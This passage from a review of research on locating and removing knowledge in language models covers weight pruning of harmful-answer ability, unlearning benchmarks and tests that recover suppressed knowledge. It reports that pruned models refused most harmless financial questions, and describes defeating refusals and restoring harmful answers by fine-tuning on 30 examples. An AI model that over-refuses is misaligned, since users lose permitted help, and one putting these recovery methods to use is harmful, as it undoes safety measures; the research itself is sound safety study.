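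They measured the result by exposure, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible phone numbers minus the base-2 logarithm of the real number's rank in the model's ordering. Each point of exposure therefore halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, which means the real numbers ranked about 60 times further down. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But a BERT model that had never trained on the emails had an exposure of only 1.58. The treated model still ranked the real numbers about 300 times higher than that model did, so it still held information about them.

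Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, applied gradient scores to single weights in much larger models. Their method, B-TAP, adapts an older compression score called SNIP. The target was the ability to write harmful answers, such as malware or hate speech, after someone has got round the model's refusals. They collected such answers from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled, and defined the loss L as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the harmful answer. The score of a weight W is

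I = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the slope of the loss as W changes. If the loss followed a straight line all the way to W = 0, its value there would be

L(0) ≈ L(W) − W × ∂L/∂W = L(W) − I

Deleting the weight therefore changes the loss by about −I. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful answer about 1% less likely. A negative score thus marks a weight that supports the answer. A weight of −0.3 with the same gradient has a score of +0.006, and deleting it would make the harmful answer slightly more likely, so B-TAP keeps it. The usual version of SNIP ignores the sign, so it would score both weights as important to the harmful answer.

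Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues score every weight again on harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign because a large effect in either direction makes a weight worth protecting. If S_harm(q) is the top fraction q of weights on the harmful answers and S_useful(p) is the top fraction p on the harmless ones, B-TAP deletes the set difference:

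S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_useful(p)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the 0.004% of weights that scored highest on harmful answers as candidates for deletion, but protected the 0.07% that scored highest on harmless ones. They report deleting no more than about 0.001% of each model's weights. If so, the protection step spared roughly three-quarters of Llama's candidates because they were also among the most useful weights for ordinary tasks. The method therefore relies heavily on this step to separate the harmful behaviour from the rest.

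The formula estimates the effect of deleting one weight while all the others stay in place. B-TAP deletes tens of thousands at once, so the sum of their scores only roughly estimates the combined effect. Orgad and colleagues tried several values of p and q and kept the pair that best balanced harmfulness against factual accuracy on a validation set.

### How far the deletions reduced harmful answers

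Orgad and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion and 160,000 to 320,000 in one with 32 billion.

An automatic classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and useful its answer was. The harmfulness scores below come from tests that used a standard method of getting round refusals:

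| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 14B before | Qwen2.5 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on reasoning tests | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Harmful answers almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by about four or five points. The effect depended on which weights were deleted, not only on how many. When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights of similar size from the same parts of each network as a control, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. Deleting the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmfulness less, especially in the Qwen models.

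The deletions were less effective against stronger attacks. When the researchers combined two ways of disabling refusals and used a separate set of harmful requests, the pruned Llama model scored 0.35 and the original scored 0.67. In the same test, the smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one scored 0.46. A determined attacker could therefore still get some usable answers, especially from the largest model.

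Deleting weights chosen from examples of one kind of harm also suppressed other kinds. For example, deleting weights identified from malware examples reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This suggests that the weights support some general part of complying with harmful requests, because information about malware is of no use in writing hate speech. The weights were few but spread across many layers. In Llama, the researchers had to delete the chosen weights across 16 consecutive layers, half the model, to match the effect of deleting them all. In the Qwen models, no run of consecutive layers covering half the model was enough. By contrast, deleting weights in five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal in all three models.

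### Refusing more often, or being less able to answer

A pruned model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it refuses more often. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced Mistral-7B's unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.17%, but its refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2% on harmful requests and from 22.7% to 46% on harmless ones.

Si and colleagues scored weights without using gradients. They multiplied the size of each weight by the size of the signals reaching it while the model wrote its response, then divided the result for unsafe responses by the result for safe ones. They pruned one component at a time, removing a tenth of its weights and recalculating the scores, until they had deleted about 3% of the model. The faster of their two search procedures took under eight minutes. Pruning the same share of every component at once ruined the model and left more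 unsafe responses.

In Si and colleagues' experiments, the pruned model processed unsafe prompts much as before, but it gave a lower probability to the first words of an unsafe response and a higher probability to a refusal. They describe their method as removing the subnetworks behind unsafe behaviour, but these results seem to reflect a narrower change in which response the model starts. The results give little evidence about whether the model could still finish a dangerous response.

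Pruning with B-TAP also made models more cautious. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3% before pruning. The pruned Qwen models usually apologised before answering. However, when Orgad and colleagues tested pruned models whose refusals they had disabled, the models often produced broken or repetitive text in response to harmful requests, so increased refusal accounts for only part of the effect.

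The four methods differ most in how much of the model they delete:

| Method | Score for each unit | What it deletes | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN, by Wu and colleagues | Effect on the private text's probability, averaged as the neuron goes from off to normal | Feed-forward neurons | About 0.5% of these neurons |
| Selective pruning, by Pochinkov and Schoots | Average activation on the forget set divided by that on the retain set | Feed-forward or attention neurons | 2% per round in the main experiment |
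| Pruning of unsafe tickets, by Si and colleagues | Weight size times incoming signal, unsafe responses divided by safe ones | Single weights, one component at a time | About 3% of all weights |
| B-TAP, by Orgad and colleagues | Weight times gradient, keeping the sign | Single weights outside a protected set | 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights |

### Training that makes a behaviour easier to cut out

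The separation that Orgad and colleagues found depends on the model's earlier training. They compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and measured how much B-TAP could reduce harmfulness while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced harmfulness by 92.2% after alignment training but only 47.5% before it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training, the reduction was 12.2% when the researchers disabled refusals.

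The developers of the open model OLMo 3 7B released versions from successive stages of training, which allows a finer comparison. With refusals disabled and a budget of ten points, the reduction was 38.5% after training on example conversations and 94.1% after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer good responses to bad ones. B-TAP also worked better on larger Qwen2.5 models. It could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, did so with a considerable loss of general ability at 7 billion, and separated them much more cleanly at 14 and 32 billion.

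Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training concentrates the production of harmful answers in a small set of weights. Their evidence is only suggestive, because successive versions of a model differ in more than their safety training, and Orgad and colleagues call for a more controlled study. If they are right, the small set exists partly because the model was trained against the behaviour, so one should not expect to find such a set for every kind of knowledge.

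They found a similar separation in a second behaviour. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Deleting certain weights before this training reduced the spread to other subjects, but the model still learned to give the narrow bad advice.

### The same method aimed at facts

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to factual recall, to check whether it could isolate any ability they chose. They had each model answer 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and scored the weights that supported the answers. They used the same protection step and again tried a range of values for p and q.

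Deletions aimed at factual knowledge failed to remove it selectively. In all three models, they reduced accuracy on trivia and the ability to write harmful answers roughly in proportion. Deletions aimed at harmful answers, by contrast, sharply reduced harmfulness before accuracy on trivia suffered much. Orgad and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge is not separable in the way that harmful answering is, perhaps because recalling facts relies on basic language processing that the model uses for everything.

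The models, method and range of settings were the same, and only the target changed. Success in suppressing harmful answers is therefore no evidence that the same kind of cut can remove facts from a model.

The control has a weakness. Orgad and colleagues tracked the model's ability to write harmful answers alongside its factual recall, and the classifier gives higher scores to answers that are specific and useful. A model that has forgotten many facts will write vaguer instructions, so its harmfulness score would fall somewhat even if the deletion had affected only facts. Tracking an ability that needs few facts, such as arithmetic, would give a cleaner test.

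Orgad and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring weights for trivia and for harmful answers hardly overlapped, yet deleting the trivia weights impaired the model's ability to give harmful answers. One ability can therefore depend on another even when their top-ranked weights are largely separate.

### Why small sets of facts gave a different result

The learned masks of Bayazit and colleagues suppressed small sets of facts in GPT-2 with little damage to other facts, which seems to conflict with the TriviaQA control. The breadth of the target probably explains much of the difference. Each set in the GPT-2 experiments had 11 to 40 closely related facts, and all other facts counted as knowledge to keep. A thousand trivia questions on unrelated subjects have little in common except that answering them requires recall. The weights that score highest on average across those questions are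 probably the ones that help with recall in general, and deleting them would affect most of what the model knows.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. Training a mask tests many deletions together and revises them over thousands of steps, whereas B-TAP estimates the effect of each deletion separately. If a model has two routes to the same fact, deleting either one may change little, so both can receive low scores even though deleting both would suppress the fact. The three connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 behaved much like this. Recalculating the scores after each round, as in selective pruning, helps because the second route becomes important once the first is gone.

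Model size is a less convincing explanation. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights, and the smallest model in the TriviaQA control has 8 billion. Harmful answers were easier to separate in larger models. If the same is true of facts, which is uncertain, the control should have worked better than the masks.

The two studies also measured success differently. Bayazit and colleagues mostly measured perplexity, which rose only modestly for several of their fact sets, while the TriviaQA control counted correct answers. Running B-TAP on a dozen related facts in one of the larger models, and training a mask for 1,000 unrelated facts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the target and how much from the method.

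### What the pruned models could still do

Orgad and colleagues found that pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, though somewhat less well. After pruning, Llama 3.1 8B recognised all harmful requests as harmful, up from 99%, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Its explanations of why a request was harmful fell in quality from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and those of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The researchers had to bypass refusals to obtain these results, because the pruned models refused to explain the harm in almost every case.

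This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it may seem, because someone can explain why making a poison is dangerous without knowing how to make one. Fine-tuning gives a better test. After Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, the models produced harmful answers again, including to requests outside the training examples. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the models the details needed for such varied requests, so the weights must still have contained much of that information.

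The recovery was incomplete. After fine-tuning and a further step to get round refusals, a second AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions. The median for unpruned models was 9. Pruned models received more low scores, often for answers with the right headings and vocabulary but no usable detail. Orgad and colleagues say in their main text that fine-tuning "largely restores" the ability, but in an appendix they call the recovery partial. The scores fit the more cautious description better. The deletion may have destroyed the missing knowledge, or 30 examples may have been too few to bring it back.

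Orgad and colleagues conclude that B-TAP disrupts the production of harmful answers but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. That fits how B-TAP chooses weights, which is by their effect on the probability of an answer. A weight that helps the model start or organise an answer can score as highly as one that stores a fact the answer needs. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning was more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour, but they did not test how quickly retraining would restore it. They also left open whether their cuts had removed a model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text that looks like code. Activation scores cannot distinguish the two, because a neuron that recognises the layout of a program and one that stores a rule of Python are both active on code and inactive on most other text.

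## Experiments in which the storage location is known

Learned masks and importance scores both produce a list of weights, but in a normally trained model nobody has a correct list to check it against. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking it against the weights picked by a second localisation method is circular, because this shows only that the two methods agree, and both could be wrong. Deleting the weights and watching the fact disappear doesn't prove that they stored it either, since a deletion can also block the fact's route to the output.

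To get round this problem, researchers have tested whether a supposed location predicts how well an edit there will work. They have also written new information into weights they chose beforehand, so that they knew the correct location before running any localisation method.

### Tracing a fact and then editing it

The editing method ROME uses a procedure called causal tracing to locate facts. The procedure first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. It then adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Finally, it repeats the noisy run but copies in the signals from the first run at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rose to 0.46, those layers would score about 0.5, because they would have restored about half of the lost probability.

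Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single feed-forward layer, and repeated this at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and edits work best there, then a fact should be easy to overwrite at a layer where its tracing score is high.

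At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason may be that ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so facts differed little in how easy they were to overwrite. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing scores correlated with success in one variant of the task, which trained the model to produce the true answer from the noisy prompt. This variant is nearly the same as causal tracing, yet even there the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing scores did.

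Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could change the model's answers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layers. Holmov and colleagues found that an edit can override the original fact without erasing it.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localisation methods on sentences they had stored in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the training data for their four models ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward neurons and fine-tuned only the weights leading out of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. Then they counted how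 many of the chosen neurons each method found.

They also tried the methods on texts that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where these are stored, so the researchers switched off the neurons that each method picked and measured how well the model could still continue the target text and other memorised texts. For the largest model, Pythia 6.9B, the results were as follows. Each sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons, and each method could pick 0.5%:

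| Method | Planted neurons found (%) | Loss of accuracy on the target text (points) | Loss on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly on or off | 82.3 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Learned mask, any value | 71.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Activation size | 59.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Averaged gradients, as in DEPN | 39.6 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learned masks did best at finding planted neurons and at suppressing the target text. Chang and colleagues attribute this to masks testing many neurons together. On smaller models, they also switched off every neuron one at a time and measured the damage. This search took a great deal of compute but did worse than the masks, which suggests that the effects of deleting single neurons poorly predict the effect of deleting many together.

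This gives some independent support to the kind of mask that Bayazit and colleagues trained. But when the methods could pick only as many neurons as the researchers had chosen to store the sentence, the best method found just under half of those neurons in Pythia 6.9B. Some of these misses may not be errors, because some of the chosen neurons may play no real part in producing the sentence even after fine-tuning.

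The masks were also imprecise on naturally memorised text. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address damaged other addresses too, and there was similar damage among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the masks failed to isolate the right neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, in which case there is no exact location to find. In the same model, switching off a fixed number of neurons generally suppressed the target text more when they were spread over 47 layers than when they were all in one layer. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews similar evidence that a memorised paragraph has no single storage point, but depends on many triggers in the preceding text and on the model's general language ability.

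### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong place

Several unlearning methods locate the target knowledge in a model's weights and fine-tune only those weights, to try to preserve everything else. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen weights. The goal was to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. In both models, fine-tuning random weights gave a slightly better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

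The methods might have found the wrong weights, so the researchers next chose where to store the knowledge. They trained each model on the retain set, picked a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons, and taught the model the forget set by changing only the weights leading out of those neurons. They then applied the same unlearning method to those weights and, separately, to a random, non-overlapping set of weights of the same size.

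They scored each result by extraction strength, which is high when a model needs to see only a little of an answer before it can complete the rest. Blending the treated model with the original in different proportions gave a curve of forgetting against retention, and a larger area under the curve means a better balance. The results for Llama were:

| Unlearning method | Area when updating the planted region | Area when updating a random region | p-value of the difference |
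|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 |
| NPO, which treats the answers as rejected responses | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 |
| RMU, which pushes internal signals in a random direction | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 |

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference in either model. Another test on invented personal records gave the same result, with areas of 0.482 and 0.473. Lee and colleagues then trained the feed-forward layers directly to reproduce their outputs from before the model learned the forget set. Updating a random region achieved this about as well as updating the planted region. They conclude that unlearning may not depend on changing any particular set of weights.

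When updates were confined to the random region, the weights where the forget set had been planted stayed frozen as they were when the model had just learned it. Whatever information they contained was still there afterwards, and the updates elsewhere had only compensated for it. This was a clear case of suppression without removal, but measures of the model's output did not distinguish it from unlearning in the right place. The experiment did not test whether the knowledge would be easier to recover in one case than in the other.

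In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for knowledge that models had learned naturally. In two open models, they identified hundreds of weight vectors that each seemed to encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the models from using them. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective. Because the researchers had to find the vectors themselves, the storage location is less certain than in experiments where researchers plant the knowledge.

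### LACUNA, a test with personal data in known weights

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues published a larger test that plants information in individual weights. They took 1,200 invented people, each with an email address, phone number, birth city, driver's licence number and other details, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the maskable weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were maskable except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks of the network.

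The researchers then continued training two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. For text about a person, the software set the gradient to zero outside that person's group of weights, so only that group could change. Ordinary text could change every weight. The same technique can also prepare knowledge for later deletion. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise enough to be useful.

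Three groups formed the forget set and three formed the retain set. For each type of detail, the test used 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, and the model could recite all their details beforehand. Questions about the two sets always concerned different types of detail, such as email addresses for one and licence numbers for the other. Boglioni and colleagues chose this design because some methods performed poorly when the questions about both sets concerned the same type, but it makes the test easier than many real cases.

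Boglioni and colleagues use a localisation score, ROC AUC, to measure whether an unlearning method targets the weights that hold the planted data. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, with ties counting half. In the simplest version, weights are ranked by how much the method changed them. Suppose a model has five weights, two of which hold the data to be forgotten. A method changes those two by 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The planted weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changes weights regardless of location scores about 0.5, and a perfectly precise one scores 1. Boglioni and colleagues also ranked weights in other ways, for example by whether the method reversed the change made when the data was planted, and they report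 each method's best score.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits a few feed-forward layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which components to update. SimNPO fine-tunes the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, with less force as they become rarer. For comparison, the researchers built OracleGrad, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set and changes only the planted weights of the three forget groups. For email addresses in the smaller model, they found:

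| Method | Answer tokens still predicted, forget set (%) | Answer tokens still predicted, retain set (%) | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

SimNPO forgot most of the addresses and kept everything in the retain set, but it spread its changes almost evenly over planted and other weights. Its slight preference for planted weights was not specific to the people it was meant to forget. When the researchers also counted the retain groups' weights as correct, its score rose to 0.519, about what one would expect if it treated the weights of both sets alike. OracleGrad scored below 1 although it changed only planted weights, perhaps because some of them stayed the same and so produced ties.

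Targeting the known storage location also did less damage to the larger model. After the model unlearned email addresses, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 28.8 points with SimNPO and by 1.5 with OracleGrad.

### What leaked after further training

Boglioni and colleagues then checked whether the forgotten details would resurface. They briefly fine-tuned each treated model on the details of other invented people, whom it had memorised but who were in neither set. Then they prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people it leaked a detail about at least once.

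AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the email addresses of a large share of the forgotten people. SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise updates erase knowledge while imprecise ones only obscure it. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its localisation score was still about 0.515. MemFlex, with a score of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. The larger model leaked less in general, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a real property of the model or a weakness of their attack.

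Email addresses are also more predictable than the numbers, so the model could have guessed some of the leaked addresses rather than recalled them. Testing a model not trained on these people's data would show how many addresses can be guessed, which would make the leak counts easier to interpret.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in how many weights it may change, as well as in where it acts. Isolating the effect of location would require running OracleGrad's objective on an equally large random set of weights. Lee and colleagues included that control and found no benefit from the true location, but they measured only outputs. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the knowledge could be recovered but left out the control. The two studies are therefore compatible. Location may matter little for a model's outputs immediately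 after unlearning and more for how much knowledge can be recovered later, but neither study has shown this directly.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers that look up a fact rather than the later layers that extract the answer. If an edit affects only extraction, the fact is still present in the model's internal signals, and an attacker may find another way to extract it.

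### Whether to edit where the knowledge is stored

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, argue that finding knowledge and deciding where to intervene are separate problems. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through two known sets of parameters, and a localisation score identified the right set with an AUC of 0.981. They tried to unlearn 36 facts by updating either the model's own weights or small added LoRA matrices. The LoRA update gave the better balance between forgetting and damage for 35 of the 36. The better place to intervene was where the fact was stored in only 17 cases.

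The second number is close to chance, which follows almost entirely from the first. If the facts were split evenly between the two locations, as the study's 18 matched pairs suggest, a kind of update that works better 35 times out of 36 must match the storage location either 17 or 19 times. One kind of update worked better in nearly every case, so knowing the location did not help to choose between the two. The experiment doesn't show that the facts were gone, because if a fact is stored in the model's own weights and unlearning changes only the LoRA matrices, the original weights still contain it.

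Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing which weights to update, on both TOFU and LACUNA. On their version of TOFU, a random choice did better than seven of the other nine, much as Lee and colleagues had found. On LACUNA, a random choice came ninth under the NPO unlearning objective and last under SimNPO, so information about the target helped there. But the best choice depended on the objective. One method came first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO, while another went from eighth to second. Their own method therefore ranks weights by the predicted effect of the actual update, rewarding forgetting and penalising damage to other knowledge. It did well under both objectives, but under a third its rank varied with the type of personal detail and the random seed.

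How much the target knowledge shares structure with other knowledge may matter as much as where it is stored. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They used gradient masking to direct what each model learned from biology articles into a small set of weights, for a share of the training steps that varied across models from none to all. A larger share made the model's internal representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects. The researchers then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, rather than deleting the biology weights, and gave the methods no information about the training.

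At the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most separated models did under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, where the error ranges overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Separation may not be the only cause, because the same training also concentrates biology in known weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing entanglement may have changed other properties too.

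### From planted to natural knowledge

The planted knowledge in LACUNA differs from naturally learned knowledge in three ways. The training mixture contained about 3.4 billion tokens on 1,200 people, or nearly 3 million per person, far more than a model would typically see about a private individual's phone number. The planted weights are scattered at random, while ordinary training could settle on any arrangement that lowers the loss. In the larger model, each group of 200 people also had around 300 million weights to itself, whereas natural facts share weights with everything else. A method that misses planted data might do better on natural knowledge if it relies on regularities that random placement destroys, but it might also do worse because natural knowledge is more entangled.

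The best evidence that localisation can help with natural knowledge comes from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), which tested a method called LOCUS on three models with up to 8 billion weights. LOCUS targeted the biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice test of information that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The method pairs each dangerous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps the model's internal signals between them, in both directions. A component counts as important if the dangerous question's signals help the model answer and the harmless question's signals prevent it from answering.

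In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect, and the top 40% for about 79%. In the other two models, the top 20% accounted for 51% and 47%. The knowledge is concentrated, but a good deal of it lies outside any small set of components. Changing 1% of the weights in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 62.1% to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of the model's general ability. Changing 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points and kept 91.8% of general ability.

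At a similar level of forgetting, LOCUS kept 95.8% of general ability, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent on the whole model. Location explains only part of the difference, because LOCUS also steers its updates away from directions that matter for other abilities. The treated model's accuracy was still 38.9%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on the dangerous subjects raised accuracy substantially, though more slowly than after the other methods. Das and Roy describe the result as greater resistance to recovery, not as deletion.

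Knowing exactly where a model stores information would not guarantee its removal. OracleGrad changed only the planted weights and still leaked a few people's details. In one driver's licence test, it leaked exactly the same people's details as SimNPO. Licence numbers are hard to guess, so the planted weights must have kept some of the information. Gradient ascent only makes the answer less likely, and a model can stop giving an answer well before its weights have lost it. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data should confine it to particular weights from the start, instead of searching for it later.

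## Tests that try to recover suppressed knowledge

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-choice questions correctly before unlearning and 25% afterwards. A model that never learned the facts would score about 25%, and so would a model that still stores them but picks answers at random. A low score can also mean that the model refuses the questions, fails when they are worded in the usual way, or no longer works properly. Researchers therefore try to recover the knowledge, ideally with methods that could not themselves have taught it to the model.

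Testers can try to recover suppressed knowledge by rewording the question, examining the model's internal activations, rounding the weights to fewer digits, or training the model further. Further training usually exposes the most knowledge, but it can also teach the model the facts being tested, so it needs the most careful controls.

### Asking in another way

Most unlearning methods train on particular sentences, and the change may not carry over to other ways of asking for the same fact. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods with four kinds of related question. For example, if a model has been trained to forget that Prince Charles's son is Prince William, a tester can rephrase the question, use Charles's full name, ask who William's father is, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son. After unlearning, the models could still recall paraphrased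 answers, and their middle layers still held the target facts.

The paper's own method, PERMU, adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, much as causal tracing does, so that the model can no longer identify whom the question is about. It subtracts the model's original output from the noisy one and trains the model towards the difference, which lowers the probability of every word connected with the answer. In models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, PERMU improved forgetting of the target questions by up to 50.40% and of the related knowledge by up to 40.73%.

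A correct answer to a reworded question shows that the model still holds the fact, provided the fact is hard to guess. The reversed and indirect questions that Wang and colleagues use are harder to interpret, because a model may have learned who William's father is, for example, from separate sentences that nobody tried to make it forget. If the model fails every question, the tester learns only that those wordings don't recover the fact.

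Some researchers infer erasure from outputs. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) suppress the internal signals associated with a person, then train the model to refuse questions about them. They call the result true erasure if the model names the person in no more than 5% of its answers and assigns the name a low probability in the first few words. Four of their nine models qualified. Both criteria measure only the model's outputs, so a model trained to refuse firmly could qualify even if it still stored the information.

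### Models that run as agents

Agents produce much more text than a model giving a single answer, so suppressed knowledge has more places to appear. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on the details of 5,000 invented people and ran them as agents with search and lookup tools. They checked the agents' reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages and final answers, as well as a summary they requested afterwards.

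Even before any unlearning, final answers were a poor measure of what the model knew. When the details were only in the weights, the Llama 3.1 8B agent revealed the correct one in its final answer to 15.2% of questions, but revealed it somewhere for 68.2%, with the summary accounting for the whole difference. Part of the gap arose because this agent broke off or garbled its output in about half its runs, and a missing answer counted as no leak. Still, an evaluator who read only final answers would have concluded that an untreated model had forgotten most of the details.

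Yu and colleagues then applied five standard unlearning methods to the model and questioned it directly, both by asking for the detail and by offering four options. For comparison, they trained a reference model on only the people whom the other models were supposed to remember. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found:

| Model | Detail recalled freely (%) | Right option chosen (%) | General ability (0 to 1) |
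|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.9 | 100 | 0.90 |
| NPO | 52.4 | 95 | 0.90 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing other answers | 74.2 | 98 | 0.91 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 57.1 | 95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 3.4 | 61 | 0.13 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.3 | 59 | 0.00 |
| Reference model | 3.0 | 11 | 0.90 |

The three models that still worked could recognise nearly every detail. The two that had almost stopped recalling details no longer worked for other purposes, yet they still chose the right option about 60% of the time. The reference model scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so 25% is not a safe standard for forgetting. The wrong options may have looked more plausible to a model that didn't know the answer. The results also depended on the base model. In Mistral 7B, NPO reduced recognition to 40%, still well above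 the reference model's 14%.

Agents can also fail in ways that look like forgetting. The Llama model trained to say "I don't know" had a leakage score of 0.068 as an agent, almost the same as the reference model's 0.067. But 98% of its runs broke down, and it still picked the right option 95% of the time when asked directly.

Yu and colleagues also tried 20 published methods on all three models, and none demonstrably removed the details from the weights. One method, FLAT, stopped the Llama agent from revealing any detail word for word, even in response to reworded questions. The agent gave plausible wrong values instead, as a model that had lost the details might, but Yu and colleagues do not claim that FLAT removed the knowledge. The best results came from a comparison method that scrambles the person's name in the prompt before the model processes it. This method leaves every detail in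 the weights, yet it scored 0.91 overall on Mistral 7B, higher than the 0.87 of the reference model, which never learned the facts. A benchmark that tests only outputs can therefore rate good suppression above never having learned the facts, however many kinds of output it covers.

### Reading the signals between layers

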